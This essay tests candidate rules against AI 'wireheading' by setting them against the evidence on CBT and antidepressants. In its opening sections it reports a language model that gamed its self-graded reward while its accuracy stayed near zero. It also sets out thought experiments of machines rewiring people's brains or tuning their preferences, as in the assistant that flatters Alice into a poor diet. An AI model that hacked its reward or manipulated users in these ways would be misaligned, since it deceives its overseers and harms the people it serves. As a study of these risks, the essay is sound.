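# Psychotherapy and psychiatric treatment as tests of rules against wireheading

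## What is wireheading, and which rules are meant to prevent it?

Wireheading means producing pleasure or satisfaction by acting directly on the mind or brain, without improving what the person cares about. The word now appears mostly in writing on artificial intelligence, where the worry is that an AI told to maximise human happiness could satisfy that instruction with drugs or brain electrodes and leave people's lives otherwise unchanged or worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes such a system as following its instructions perfectly, since every neurochemical measure of happiness would go up.

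Like wireheading, psychotherapy and psychiatric treatment change people's moods, beliefs and desires, often with drugs and occasionally with electrodes, and many patients are better off for it. A rule that keeps a machine from wireheading people might therefore also keep it from helping them when they are ill. Real treatments are a good test of such rules because clinicians have used them for decades and researchers have measured many of their effects.

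### Where the word comes from

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the term in a 1969 novella, *Death by Ecstasy*. In his stories, a wirehead is someone with an implant that feeds current to the brain's pleasure centre, and wireheads usually die because they stop looking after themselves. Niven had in mind experiments from the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever for a pulse of current to the brain. The term has since broadened, and *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, defines wireheading as bypassing the usual reward circuit to increase happiness directly, whether with drugs or wires.

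AI researchers also use "wireheading" for something that happens inside a machine. AISafety.info, an introductory site, distinguishes two senses: an AI may raise its own reward signal without doing its task, or it may make people feel good while leaving out much of what makes life worth living. Africa and Ting (2025) produced the machine version on a small scale in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two modest language models on simple tasks and, in one condition, used each model's grade of its own work as its reward. When one of the models wrote summaries in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05. With outside grading, accuracy was about 0.20. The human sense is the one that bears on psychiatry, but the experiment is a fair illustration of it. A person's happiness score can be high when their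 life is going badly, much as the model's grade was high when its summaries were inaccurate.

### The machine that makes people happy

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) considers what a very powerful and very literal machine might do if its goal were to maximise pleasure. It starts from a finding in neuroscience that pleasure seems to be a "gloss" that certain small regions of the brain add to a sensation, and that no sensation is pleasant without it. The machine could use advanced drugs or neurosurgery to add this gloss to everything people feel, or to a single experience that is easy to supply, such as lying motionless on the ground.

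They argue that changing the goal from pleasure to satisfying desires does not help much. People's desires conflict with other people's desires and often with their own, so no world could satisfy them all. Rewiring everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground would be easier than building a utopia around people's current desires.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) points out that a programmer cannot write "happiness" into code as a basic term, but has to define it, ultimately in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. If that definition differs from what people mean by happiness, the machine can achieve the goal as written in a way nobody intended, which Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation". A commentary on the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) goes through his example. If the goal is to make people smile,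 the machine paralyses their faces into a grin. If the programmers then forbid interfering with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is "make us happy", it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres and leaves them on.

According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom argues that a machine clever enough to know what its makers meant would still aim to produce smiles, not to do what they intended. IEET's commentary mentions Richard Loosemore's objection that this assumes one style of AI, which developers need not adopt.

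These are thought experiments, and nobody has seen a machine do any of this. Developers train today's chatbots largely on human judgements of their answers, rather than on a definition of happiness written in code, but a milder form of the problem remains. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health produces more of it than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and content, without any electrode in her brain.

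It also matters who decides. Most people who would think it insane to force electrodes on a population that objects would hesitate over whether to let an adult choose one. Much of the AI literature is about the forced case, while medicine, where patients consent, mostly raises questions closer to the voluntary one.

The classic argument that something is lost even when wireheading is voluntary comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experience. Someone floating in its tank, with electrodes on the brain, would be convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, and with good reason, because we want to do certain things rather than just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact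 with a reality that nobody has manufactured. The machine deceives its user, because the novel and the friend do not exist, while Niven's implant gives pleasure without creating any false belief. This difference matters for writing rules.

### Eight candidate rules

Each of the following eight rules states in one line an idea already found in AI safety, philosophy or medicine. No government, professional body or AI company has issued them as a code, and their short names are for convenience and do not appear in the literature.

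1. Route rule: do not act directly on the brain's machinery of mood or reward.
2. Reasons rule: change a mind only by offering reasons the person can weigh and reject.
3. Truth rule: do not make people feel better by giving them false beliefs.
4. Aim rule: do not treat pleasant feeling as the goal in itself.
5. Illness rule: change mood or desire only to treat an illness.
6. Consent rule: change a person only with informed agreement given beforehand.
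7. Endorsement rule: permit only changes the person approves of afterwards.
8. No-shift rule: do not move a person's preferences away from where they would have gone without the AI.

Most people think of the route rule first when they hear about the electrode. One advantage is that an outsider can check whether it has been followed, because a drug or a current is easier to detect than a motive. The most similar published rule is the clause about facial muscles in Bostrom's example, which he includes to show that it fails.

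The reasons rule reflects a dislike of manipulation, since people can reject an argument but can't argue with a dose of a drug. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a commitment not to let them be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That commitment is much looser than the reasons rule, which would rule out every influence except argument. The stricter idea is older than the *Model Spec*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, says in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* that he cares whether people reached a good state through their own efforts, and that a hidden "puppet master" would make that state less valuable even if nobody ever found out.

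The same essay gives an example that fits the truth rule. Yudkowsky would not enter a simulated world full of mindless imitation people, even if a pill could make him forget afterwards that it was a simulation. AI companies ask for something related from their models, and Anthropic, for example, lists honesty among the priorities in its constitution for Claude. But a model's duty not to lie is narrower than the truth rule, because a person can also come to hold a false belief in other ways, such as by taking a drug.

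Yudkowsky mainly argues against the idea behind the aim rule. The futurist Greg Stock once predicted to him that pills would one day supply the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky accepted that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. He grants that people tend to do what makes them happy, but argues that an action can have several effects a person values, so happiness need not be the only reason for it. To show that all value reduces to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only effect that counts, which is far harder than showing that it is usually one of them. The value he sees in scientific discovery requires both a real discovery and someone to enjoy it.

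*Happiness* reaches a similar conclusion from objective goods theory, on which friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they enjoy them. It acknowledges that once autonomy and happiness act as filters on everything else on the theory's list, it is unclear whether the list still contains many separate goods. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter, will reject the aim rule because on that view the contented wirehead has lost nothing.

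The illness rule comes from medicine, where doctors generally prescribe for a diagnosis and regulators license drugs for named conditions. The rule appeals to AI designers because it seems to avoid the question of what a good life is, since the AI would only restore health. But the concept of illness may not be enough to avoid that question.

The consent rule is also a medical rule, and it addresses the fear of forced electrodes most directly. It has well-known exceptions even in medicine. Children can give only limited consent, and some adults are too ill to understand what a doctor is proposing, so others decide for them.

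The endorsement rule judges a change by whether the person approves of it afterwards, rather than beforehand. The intuition, according to Carroll and colleagues, is that people's judgements tend to become more refined with time, so the best judge of a change is the person who has lived through it. They also note that the AI may have shaped that person's judgement, as in the case of Alice, who approves when asked at the end.

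This problem motivates the no-shift rule. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who warned against an advanced AI fulfilling our values by changing them. One version of the rule comes from research on recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on social media and video sites. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes estimating how a user's preferences would drift if recommendations were random, then penalising systems that push people far from that baseline. The paper acknowledges that this method will sometimes penalise safe systems.

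### How a rule can fail

A rule against wireheading is overinclusive if it forbids good treatment and underinclusive if it permits wireheading. The route rule, read literally, is overinclusive because it would stop an AI from recommending an antidepressant to a severely depressed woman who has asked for one and been helped by the same drug before. The truth rule is underinclusive because it permits a pleasure electrode as long as its owner knows exactly what it is and what it does.

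One rule can be both too strict and too lax. The route rule forbids the antidepressant but allows a chatbot that keeps a lonely man content with endless flattery. Adding clauses to forbid the chatbot may well make the rule too strict in more cases. Carroll and colleagues put several such ideas into mathematical form and found that each either rewarded some bad influence or was too cautious. An AI that avoided wireheading people by never doing anything would also never help them.

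### The treatments, and how researchers measure them

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a talking treatment, usually lasting a few months, in which patient and therapist test and revise unhelpful thoughts and change behaviour. A man convinced that his colleagues despise him might spend two weeks writing down what they actually say to him, and start going to lunch with them again. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) puts more emphasis on accepting unpleasant feelings and acting on one's values anyway, so someone who dreads public speaking gives the speech while still feeling the dread.

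People usually take antidepressants daily for months or years. The most common class, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), slows the removal of serotonin, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between nerve cells. Any improvement generally takes weeks to show, and researchers have not settled how the chemical change leads to it.

To find out whether any of these works, researchers need a measure such as a symptom scale, a questionnaire that adds up symptoms into a score. The PHQ-9, a common scale for depression, has nine questions about the past two weeks, covering symptoms such as low mood, lost interest, and changes in sleep and appetite. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, so totals run from 0 to 27, and 10 is a usual threshold for suspecting depression. A fall in the total shows that the person reports fewer or milder symptoms, but not what caused the change.

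In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to a treatment group or a comparison group. The two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference in scores is good evidence that the treatment caused it. The comparison group may take a placebo (a dummy pill), receive ordinary care or wait for treatment.

An effect size expresses that difference on a common scale. It is usually the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Suppose that treated patients finish a trial with an average of 11 on the PHQ-9, untreated patients finish with an average of 14, and the standard deviation is 6. The effect size is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect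 size of 0.5 means that about 69 per cent of treated patients end up better off than the average untreated patient, compared with 50 per cent if the treatment did nothing. Effect sizes also depend heavily on the comparison group. The same therapy usually has a larger effect size against a waiting list than against a convincing placebo, so effect sizes from trials with different comparison groups cannot be used to rank two treatments.

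## Does cognitive behavioural therapy change beliefs by giving reasons?

CBT looks more like an argument than any other psychiatric treatment does. The therapist and patient take one of the patient's gloomy beliefs and ask whether it is true. If the reasons rule permits any treatment, it should permit CBT. The truth rule should also permit it, provided that patients' beliefs become more accurate.

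### How the method works

CBT grew largely out of the cognitive therapy that the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s. Beck started from the idea that feelings come from how people interpret events, which they usually do in a moment and without noticing. Psychologists call this interpretation an appraisal. For example, two men text the same friend and get no reply. One assumes she is busy and forgets about it, while the other thinks "she's sick of me" and has a miserable evening.

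Beck thought that depressed people typically see themselves as inadequate, the world as too demanding and the future as hopeless, and that they blame themselves for failures but struggle to take credit for successes. He thought these quick thoughts came from schemas, the settled assumptions people use to make sense of events. Someone with an active depressive schema interprets new events to fit it. Their behaviour then makes things worse, as when the second man stops texting his friend, hears nothing from her, and takes the silence as proof.

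The therapist's main tool is guided questioning, also called Socratic questioning. The therapist asks patients questions they can answer from their own knowledge, rather than telling them they are wrong. Examples are "What exactly happened?", "Is there anything that doesn't fit?" and "What would you say to a friend who thought this?" Patients draw their own conclusions, and sometimes decide that the original thought was right.

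A thought record is the written version, which patients usually fill in at home. Suppose Tom, an apprentice electrician, fails his licensing exam. His record might look like this, with ratings from 0 to 100.

| Step | What Tom writes |
|---|---|
| Situation | Opened the results email. Failed by six marks. |
| Feelings | Sadness 85, shame 80 |
| Automatic thought | "I failed, so I am worthless." Belief: 90 |
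| Evidence for it | I failed. Most of my class passed. I'd told everyone I would pass. |
| Evidence against it | I passed the practical part. My supervisor gives me the harder jobs. Dave failed last year and he's a good electrician. |
| Revised thought | "I failed because I hardly studied the regulations. That was stupid, but it doesn't make me worthless." Belief: 75 |
| Ratings afterwards | Original thought 35, sadness 50, shame 45 |

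The first half of Tom's automatic thought is true, and nothing in the record disputes it. The problem is the inference he makes with the word "so", which relies on the unstated premise that anyone who fails an exam is worthless. When the therapist asks about Dave, Tom has to apply the premise to Dave as well or stop applying it to himself. This is an ordinary argument from consistency, and Tom can resist it. He might reply that Dave had a new baby at home that year while he had no excuse, and the therapist would then have to answer that.

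The revised thought isn't especially cheerful, and it adds the unflattering fact that Tom hardly studied. He still half believes that he is worthless and feels sad, as one would expect of someone who has just failed an exam.

When a belief is a prediction, the therapist may suggest a behavioural experiment. Tom expects that his workmates will stop taking him seriously if they find out, and rates this belief at 80. He writes the prediction down, tells two of them at lunch, and compares what they do with what he wrote. One of them might shrug and say he failed twice himself, or they might laugh at Tom all week. Either way, Tom learns something that discussion could not have taught him.

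### Does CBT correct errors or install cheerful ones?

Beck's account assumes that the gloomy belief is usually the mistaken one, but experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979 gave psychologists some reason to doubt this. Students could press a button and watch whether a light came on, and in some versions the button made no difference. According to *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, the mildly depressed students were better at noticing this, while the non-depressed students systematically overestimated their control. They did so when the light came on often or when they wanted it to, and they underestimated their control when the outcome was unwelcome.

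Depressive realism is the idea that depressed people see more accurately than others. *Illusions of causality* recounts that psychologists first explained it by supposing that healthy people have self-serving biases that make them feel in control and protect them from depression. These biases are also called positive illusions. If they are a normal part of mental health, therapy might succeed by giving depressed people the mistaken beliefs that everyone else has, which the truth rule would forbid.

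Later evidence has given little support to depressive realism. Moore and Fresco's *Depressive realism* (2012) combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found an overall effect size of 0.07 in favour of depressed people, well short of even a small effect.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, then repeated the light experiment in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. The university's press text, published in Neuroscience News as *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, describes the design. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press the button. The button did nothing for two groups, and the light came on a quarter of the time for one and three quarters of the time for the other. A third group had some control over the light. Participants also guessed their own scores on an intelligence test,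 as a measure of overconfidence.

Depressive symptoms were not associated with greater accuracy in either sample. Among the online workers, the more depressed people overestimated their control, although the researchers suspect that anxiety explains this. Among the students, depression made little difference. Depression was unrelated to overconfidence in both samples.

One critic of the replication, quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, objected that the team had rerun only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings. She also denied that depressed people see the world more accurately in general, and said that later research had identified the particular conditions under which the effect occurs. Her claim is more modest than the one that became popular, and it gives little support to the idea that recovery from depression requires illusions.

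*Illusions of causality* offers another explanation, which doesn't involve self-flattery. Depressed people tend to be passive, so they press the button less often. Someone who presses on almost every round rarely sees what the light does when they don't press, and can easily conclude that they control it. Someone who often doesn't press sees both cases and can compare them. On this account, the depressed students happened to collect better data on one odd task, rather than seeing life more clearly.

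Outside the laboratory, passivity often has the opposite effect. The man who has stopped texting his friend doesn't find out whether she would reply. If this is right, behavioural experiments help people form truer beliefs by getting them to collect evidence that depression had kept them from collecting.

Deciding whether one is worthless differs from estimating one's control over a light because it has no correct answer that a researcher set in advance. We can use a truth rule to check whether Tom passed the practical exam, but to check his worth we would also need a theory of what makes a person worth something. Much of what therapists and patients discuss is similarly part factual and part evaluative, and the rule can apply only to the factual part.

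*Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) describes an experiment much closer to Tom's case. The researchers gave depressed and non-depressed students solvable problems, unsolvable problems or no problems, and then tested everyone on anagrams. The depressed students generally did worse, but they improved when they blamed their earlier failure on the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. The problems they had failed were impossible, so the more comforting explanation was also the correct one. But the experiment doesn't show that the explanation helped because it was correct. Blaming the problems might have helped students just as much if they had failed at easy ones, and a therapist who cared only about scores would have no reason to distinguish between the two cases.

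The truth rule would keep a therapist from exploiting that second possibility, but it does less to prevent selective attention. A therapist who questions every gloomy thought and lets every hopeful one pass could leave a patient with a rosier picture than the facts support, even if nobody said anything false. The column for evidence in favour of the thought offers some protection, if the therapist takes it seriously.

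### How much does CBT help?

The newest large meta-analysis, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Mental Disorders in Adults* (Pim Cuijpers and colleagues, 2025), pools the results of 375 randomised trials with 32,968 patients. For depression, the effect size was between 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.0, about 84 per cent of treated patients would finish better off than the average untreated one. Across disorders, effects ranged from 0.31 for bipolar disorder to 1.27 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

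These figures are probably too high. Across the disorders, effects were above 0.94 in trials that compared therapy with a waiting list and from 0.22 to 1.13 in trials that compared it with ordinary care. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, cite considerable evidence that waiting lists inflate the apparent benefit of therapy for depression.

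The quality of the evidence is also a problem. Only 10 per cent of the trials had a low risk of bias and 56 per cent had a high risk, according to the National Elf Service's *One therapy, many disorders*, a review of the 2025 meta-analysis. The researchers rated the certainty of the evidence for depression as low or very low. They also found signs that up to a fifth of the relevant studies were missing, presumably because trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Correcting for this made the effects smaller but did not remove them.

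CBT's results are less impressive in general practice, where most depressed people are treated. Carey (2025), in *Are CBT, cognitive therapy and behavioural activation for depression effective*, found that CBT beat inactive comparisons such as waiting lists, with an effect size of 0.44, but did no better than other active treatments.

CBT seems to help many depressed people by a moderate amount, though nobody knows the amount very precisely. The 2025 meta-analysis included only therapies in which patients examine and revise their thoughts as a core component. But trials of these therapies test the whole treatment, including the weekly appointments, the homework and a sympathetic listener, so other kinds of study are needed to find out whether the reasons cause the improvement.

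### Are changed beliefs what helps?

In 1996 the psychologist Neil Jacobson and his colleagues compared full cognitive therapy with one of its ingredients, behavioural activation, in which patients plan and carry out activities likely to be rewarding, such as seeing friends or finishing a neglected job. Patients who received only behavioural activation did as well as those who received the full therapy, both at the end of treatment and in avoiding relapse over the next two years. The researchers thought the result challenged the idea that a therapist must directly confront and change a patient's deep negative beliefs.

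A 2006 trial suggested that behavioural activation was better than cognitive therapy for severe depression, but Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019), in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT)*, point out that no one had replicated that finding. There is stronger evidence that activation does about as well as the full treatment than that it does better.

Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the Components of Treatment for Depression*, argues that Jacobson's results do not necessarily show that activation is the essential ingredient of cognitive therapy. A treatment can have two ingredients that would each be enough alone. Activation may also itself change beliefs. If Tom goes back to work and fixes a difficult fault, he has new evidence that he isn't worthless, even if nobody discusses it with him.

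Researchers have therefore also tried to measure beliefs directly. In a mediation study, they measure a possible cause of improvement, such as dysfunctional attitudes (rigid beliefs like "if I fail at something, I am a failure as a person"), and estimate how much of the therapy's benefit comes through changes in it. The order of events matters because people think more kindly of themselves when their mood lifts. If thoughts and mood improve together, either could be the cause.

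*Distorted thoughts as a mediator of depressive symptoms* reports that patients with more negative views of themselves and the world at week 8 of treatment tended to have worse symptoms at week 12, which is the order Beck's theory predicts. The same paper cites a study by Quigley and colleagues in which thoughts and symptoms changed together, but changes in one did not predict later changes in the other. *Exploring Mediators of a Guided Web-Based Self-Help Intervention for People With HIV* cites three reviews which concluded that changed thinking is an important part of how CBT works for depression, and one which found little evidence for it. The evidence for changes in behaviour was not much stronger, since they were a significant mediator in three of six studies.

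Odondi, Lewis and colleagues (2013), in *Mediated effect of cognitive behavioural therapy on depression outcomes*, used a British trial called CoBalT to estimate how much of CBT's benefit came through changes in dysfunctional attitudes. They measured attitudes at six months and symptoms at twelve, so the supposed cause came first. The estimate was about 24 per cent (plausible range 16 to 41 per cent), which is roughly one point on the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom scale from 0 to 63. Separately, about 28 per cent came through metacognitive awareness, the ability to notice a thought as a thought instead of taking it for a fact.

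*Testing Mechanisms of Change for Text Message–Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports larger figures from a trial of CBT by text message for depressed young adults. Taken one at a time, increased activity accounted for 57 per cent of the benefit, reduced distortions in thinking for 41 per cent, and less repetitive negative thinking for 50 per cent. These add up to more than 100 per cent because the three changes overlap. Together they explained 63 per cent. When the researchers put all three into one model, only repetitive thinking still had a significant effect of its own. Perhaps Tom benefits most from no longer going over his failure all night, whatever he concludes about it.

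*One year follow-up and mediation in cognitive behavioral therapy* compared CBT with ACT and did not find that dysfunctional attitudes were a mechanism specific to CBT. It also cites a meta-analysis by Cristea and colleagues in which CBT generally changed dysfunctional thinking about as much as other psychotherapies or antidepressants did. The researchers found an exception when they looked only at the most common questionnaire for dysfunctional attitudes, and most of the studies were of poor quality. Still, if the general finding holds, people can come to think less harshly of themselves without anyone giving them a reason to.

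None of this shows that the arguments are useless. *Mechanisms of change and heterogeneous treatment effects* describes two ways CBT might work according to its own theory. Patients might lose their depressive schemas, or they might keep them but learn skills for handling what follows. In the second case, Tom may still think he is worthless but get better at answering the thought, a change that a questionnaire about beliefs could easily miss. According to the paper, the biggest challenge in the field is proving that a change in the mediator causes the fall in symptoms.

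### How much of CBT would the two rules permit?

The reasons rule fairly easily permits the parts of CBT that rely on argument. Guided questioning and the thought record give Tom considerations to weigh, and he is free to leave his rating at 90. The rule also permits a behavioural experiment, since the experiment gives him evidence and the therapist does not control the result. A therapist does have authority over an unhappy patient who may be eager to please, which makes it harder for the patient to reject what the therapist suggests. But the same is true of teachers and doctors, and few people would say that a teacher never gives reasons.

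Behavioural activation is harder to classify. Suppose an AI encourages Tom to go running with a friend twice a week, and after a month he feels less worthless. Tom had a reason to start, because the AI told him that it would probably help, but he did not come to think better of himself by weighing a reason for doing so. A strict reading of the rule requires every change of mind to come through reasons, so it forbids this. A looser reading requires only that Tom had reasons to begin. That allows activation, but it also allows any pill or electrode that he accepts because it will probably make him feel better. The reasons rule doesn't settle whether a run differs from a pill in some other way.

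Habit raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Patients repeatedly fill in thought records until the questions come to them automatically. The twentieth record may add practice but no new argument. A strict rule would permit the first record, but the twentieth would be hard to justify under it, although most people would see the practice as Tom getting better at reasoning for himself.

A man who feels worthless may start to feel otherwise without hearing any argument, because an intelligent therapist listens to him for an hour every week and seems to like him. He might treat this as evidence that he is likeable, but more often the therapist's warmth probably changes how he feels without any such reasoning. The evidence on how much warmth matters is mixed. Carey found no evidence that self-help CBT, which keeps the reasoning but mostly removes the therapist, works for depression in general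 practice. Yet the young adults in the text-message trial improved without a therapist in the room.

The strict reasons rule might preserve more or less of CBT's benefit than the roughly one quarter that the CoBalT figure suggests. Attitudes can change without argument, as they seem to do on antidepressants, so the share due to argument could be smaller. It could also be larger, because arguments can help without changing the attitudes on the questionnaire, for instance by ending a night of brooding. But the component studies and the mediation studies both suggest that a strict rule would deprive patients of much of the benefit, even in the treatment that suits it best. Behavioural activation on its own, which the strict rule forbids, did as well as the full package in Jacobson's trial.

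The truth rule permits much more, including running with a friend and practising a skill, since neither creates a false belief. Warmth is acceptable if it is real, so a therapist who pretended to like Tom would break the rule, as would a machine that claimed a fondness it didn't have. The rule would also stop a therapist from telling Tom that he is sure to pass next time. He would lose little by this, since a good therapist would instead ask how he plans to learn the regulations.

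## Do antidepressants manufacture contentment?

When Tom examines the thought that he is worthless, he can decide that the evidence against it is weak and go on believing it, but an antidepressant acts on his brain whether or not anything has persuaded him. Of the eight rules, the route rule, which forbids acting directly on the brain, applies most obviously here. Whether it is right to forbid antidepressants depends partly on whether they do anything like what Niven's implant does.

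### What an SSRI does in the brain

An SSRI works by blocking the serotonin transporter, the protein that carries serotonin back into the nerve cells that released it. The blocking begins within hours of the first dose, long before patients feel the full benefit.

Researchers can only partly explain the delay. Serotonin levels seem to take time to settle. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, cite a meta-analysis in which the levels fell during the first week of treatment and rose over the next two. They add that nobody can reliably measure serotonin between a living person's brain cells without an invasive procedure, so any account of the drug's effect on a patient's serotonin is an inference.

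The delay is also less clear-cut than patients are often told. *The complex clinical response to selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in depression* estimated the drugs' direct effect on each symptom, separately from the effects of one symptom on another. The direct effects were mainly on depressed mood and anxiety. After one week, the effect on mood was already about half as strong as it was after six. Someone who improves slightly every week may well not notice until the third or fourth.

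The psychologist Catherine Harmer and her colleagues suggested in 2009 that antidepressants first change how people process emotional information, and that mood improves later. After a week on an antidepressant, a man whose friend hasn't answered his text may still be miserable, but he is a little less likely to take her silence as a rejection. He texts again, she replies, and after a month or two of such exchanges he feels better. On this account, most of his contentment comes from his friend, and the drug makes it easier for him to notice that she likes him.

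Some evidence fits this. *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) describes imaging studies in which the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats, reacted less strongly to negative material after treatment began, often before patients felt better. Aceso Under Glass' *I take antidepressants. You're welcome* jokes, in the first person, that the drugs improve everyone except the person taking them. The blogger suspected that mould in a mattress was causing months of illness, and had spent $4,000 on having the house cleaned, but had never replaced the mattress. After restarting a second drug, the blogger ordered a new mattress and was sleeping on it within a week. This is one person's story, and neither of the drugs was an SSRI, but it illustrates how a change in the brain could lead to a real improvement in someone's life.

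Harmer's account leaves the truth rule with the question of whether antidepressants remove a gloomy bias, which would make people's beliefs more accurate, or tilt everyone towards good news, which would not. Harmer's group reported in 2004 that healthy volunteers, who presumably had no gloomy bias to remove, also shifted towards positive material on antidepressants. But Langley and colleagues tested healthy volunteers after about 26 days on an SSRI and found no significant change in emotional bias. There isn't much evidence here that these drugs give people a lasting rosy view of the world.

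### Does an SSRI correct a shortage?

If a shortage of serotonin caused depression, an SSRI would be a replacement, much as insulin is for some people with diabetes. One could then soften the route rule with an exception for restoring normal brain chemistry. According to *Fifty years on* (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023), the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen seems to have been the first to propose the shortage theory, in 1967. It became popular in the 1990s, when SSRIs came onto the market, and surveys suggest that at least 80 per cent of the public now think it is established that a "chemical imbalance" causes depression.

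In *The serotonin theory of depression*, Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence that low serotonin causes depression in an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews). They found that depressed people did not have lower levels of the substance serotonin breaks down into. Depriving people of tryptophan, the raw material for serotonin, did not lower the mood of most healthy volunteers. The two largest genetic studies, one of which covered 115,257 people, found no link between depression and the gene for the serotonin transporter. The reviewers concluded that the evidence gave no support to the theory.

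In the main reply, *A leaky umbrella has little value*, Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues (2023) accused the reviewers of mixing different kinds of study, devising their own quality criteria and reporting results selectively. Their best example is tryptophan depletion, which lowered mood in unmedicated people who had previously been depressed, with an effect size of 1.9, or about 1.1 without one extreme study. The umbrella review lists this result in its table of findings, with 97 participants, but not in its abstract. The critics also cited a meta-analysis that had found less tryptophan in the blood of depressed people.

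Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than their language suggests. The critics argue that serotonin plays some part in depression, especially in vulnerable people, but not that every depressed person is short of it. *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?* (2025) reports that leading psychiatrists dismissed the umbrella review as "much ado about nothing", saying psychiatry had never seriously held the simple theory, while many members of the public felt that their doctors had misled them.

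A drug can help without replacing anything that is missing, as a plaster cast does. But the dispute rules out the easy amendment to the route rule, which would let an AI restore normal chemistry. A doctor cannot measure a patient's serotonin, find it low and top it up, so the AI would have no agreed normal level to aim for.

### How much do antidepressants help?

*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018), the largest comparison of antidepressants, combined 522 trials with 116,477 patients. Patients counted as responding if their score on a depression scale fell by at least half, usually over about eight weeks. All 21 drugs worked better than placebo. The odds of responding ranged from 1.37 times the placebo odds for reboxetine to 2.13 times for amitriptyline. If 40 per cent of patients respond to placebo,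 about 48 per cent would respond to reboxetine and 59 per cent to amitriptyline.

The average effect size across the drugs was 0.30, between small and medium, so about 62 per cent of patients on a drug finish better off than the average patient on placebo. CBT's higher figure for depression isn't comparable, because many of those trials compared it with a waiting list instead of a placebo.

Companies funded 78 per cent of the trials, and Cipriani and colleagues rated only 18 per cent as having a low risk of bias. Effects were smaller in newer and larger trials, so the older results may be inflated. It is also hard to keep patients from knowing which pill they are taking. In Langley's experiment, 53 per cent of volunteers on the real drug guessed that they were on it, compared with about 16 per cent of those on placebo. Patients who recognise the drug by its side effects may improve partly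 because they know they are taking it.

The evidence for teenagers is much weaker. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe it as sparse and note that reanalyses have found serious reporting problems in some influential trials.

In trials that companies submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), patients on antidepressants improved by an average of 9.8 points on the Hamilton depression scale, and patients on placebo improved by 8.0. Clinicians fill in the scale, which runs from 0 to 52. Much of the improvement on placebo probably came from depression lifting by itself, as it often does, rather than from a placebo effect. The 1.8-point difference between the groups looks small, and critics have long asked whether patients would notice it.

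An average of two points could mean that everyone gains two points, or that a few people gain a great deal and most gain nothing. No trial can settle this directly, because the same patient can't spend the same eight weeks both on and off the drug. Stone and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the FDA data and inferred three overlapping groups of patients, whose scores improved a lot, moderately or hardly at all. About a quarter of patients on a drug were in the group that improved a lot, compared with about a tenth of those on placebo. The researchers concluded that roughly 15 per cent of patients get a substantial benefit from the drug itself.

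Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, suspected that the three groups were a statistical artefact. Using the same data without the milder cases, they ranked drug and placebo patients separately by how much they had improved, then compared patients at the same position in each ranking. The patient 55 per cent of the way up the drug ranking had improved by 52 per cent, and the matching patient on placebo by 38.5 per cent. Patients on the drug had improved more at every position, by between 3 and 14 percentage points, with the biggest gaps in the middle.

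This comparison needs no special assumptions as long as it is about groups. To apply it to individuals, Meyerson and colleagues had to assume that a patient would have about the same rank among patients on either pill. If so, nearly everyone with severe depression may gain a little. They admit that they cannot prove the assumption, and think the truth may lie between their account and Stone's.

### Less pain and less feeling

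Symptom scales mainly measure bad feelings, so a drug that dulled every feeling could lower a patient's score. They also include items on lost interest, on which a numb patient would score some points, but De las Cuevas argues that the scales miss much of what patients say about how they feel on antidepressants.

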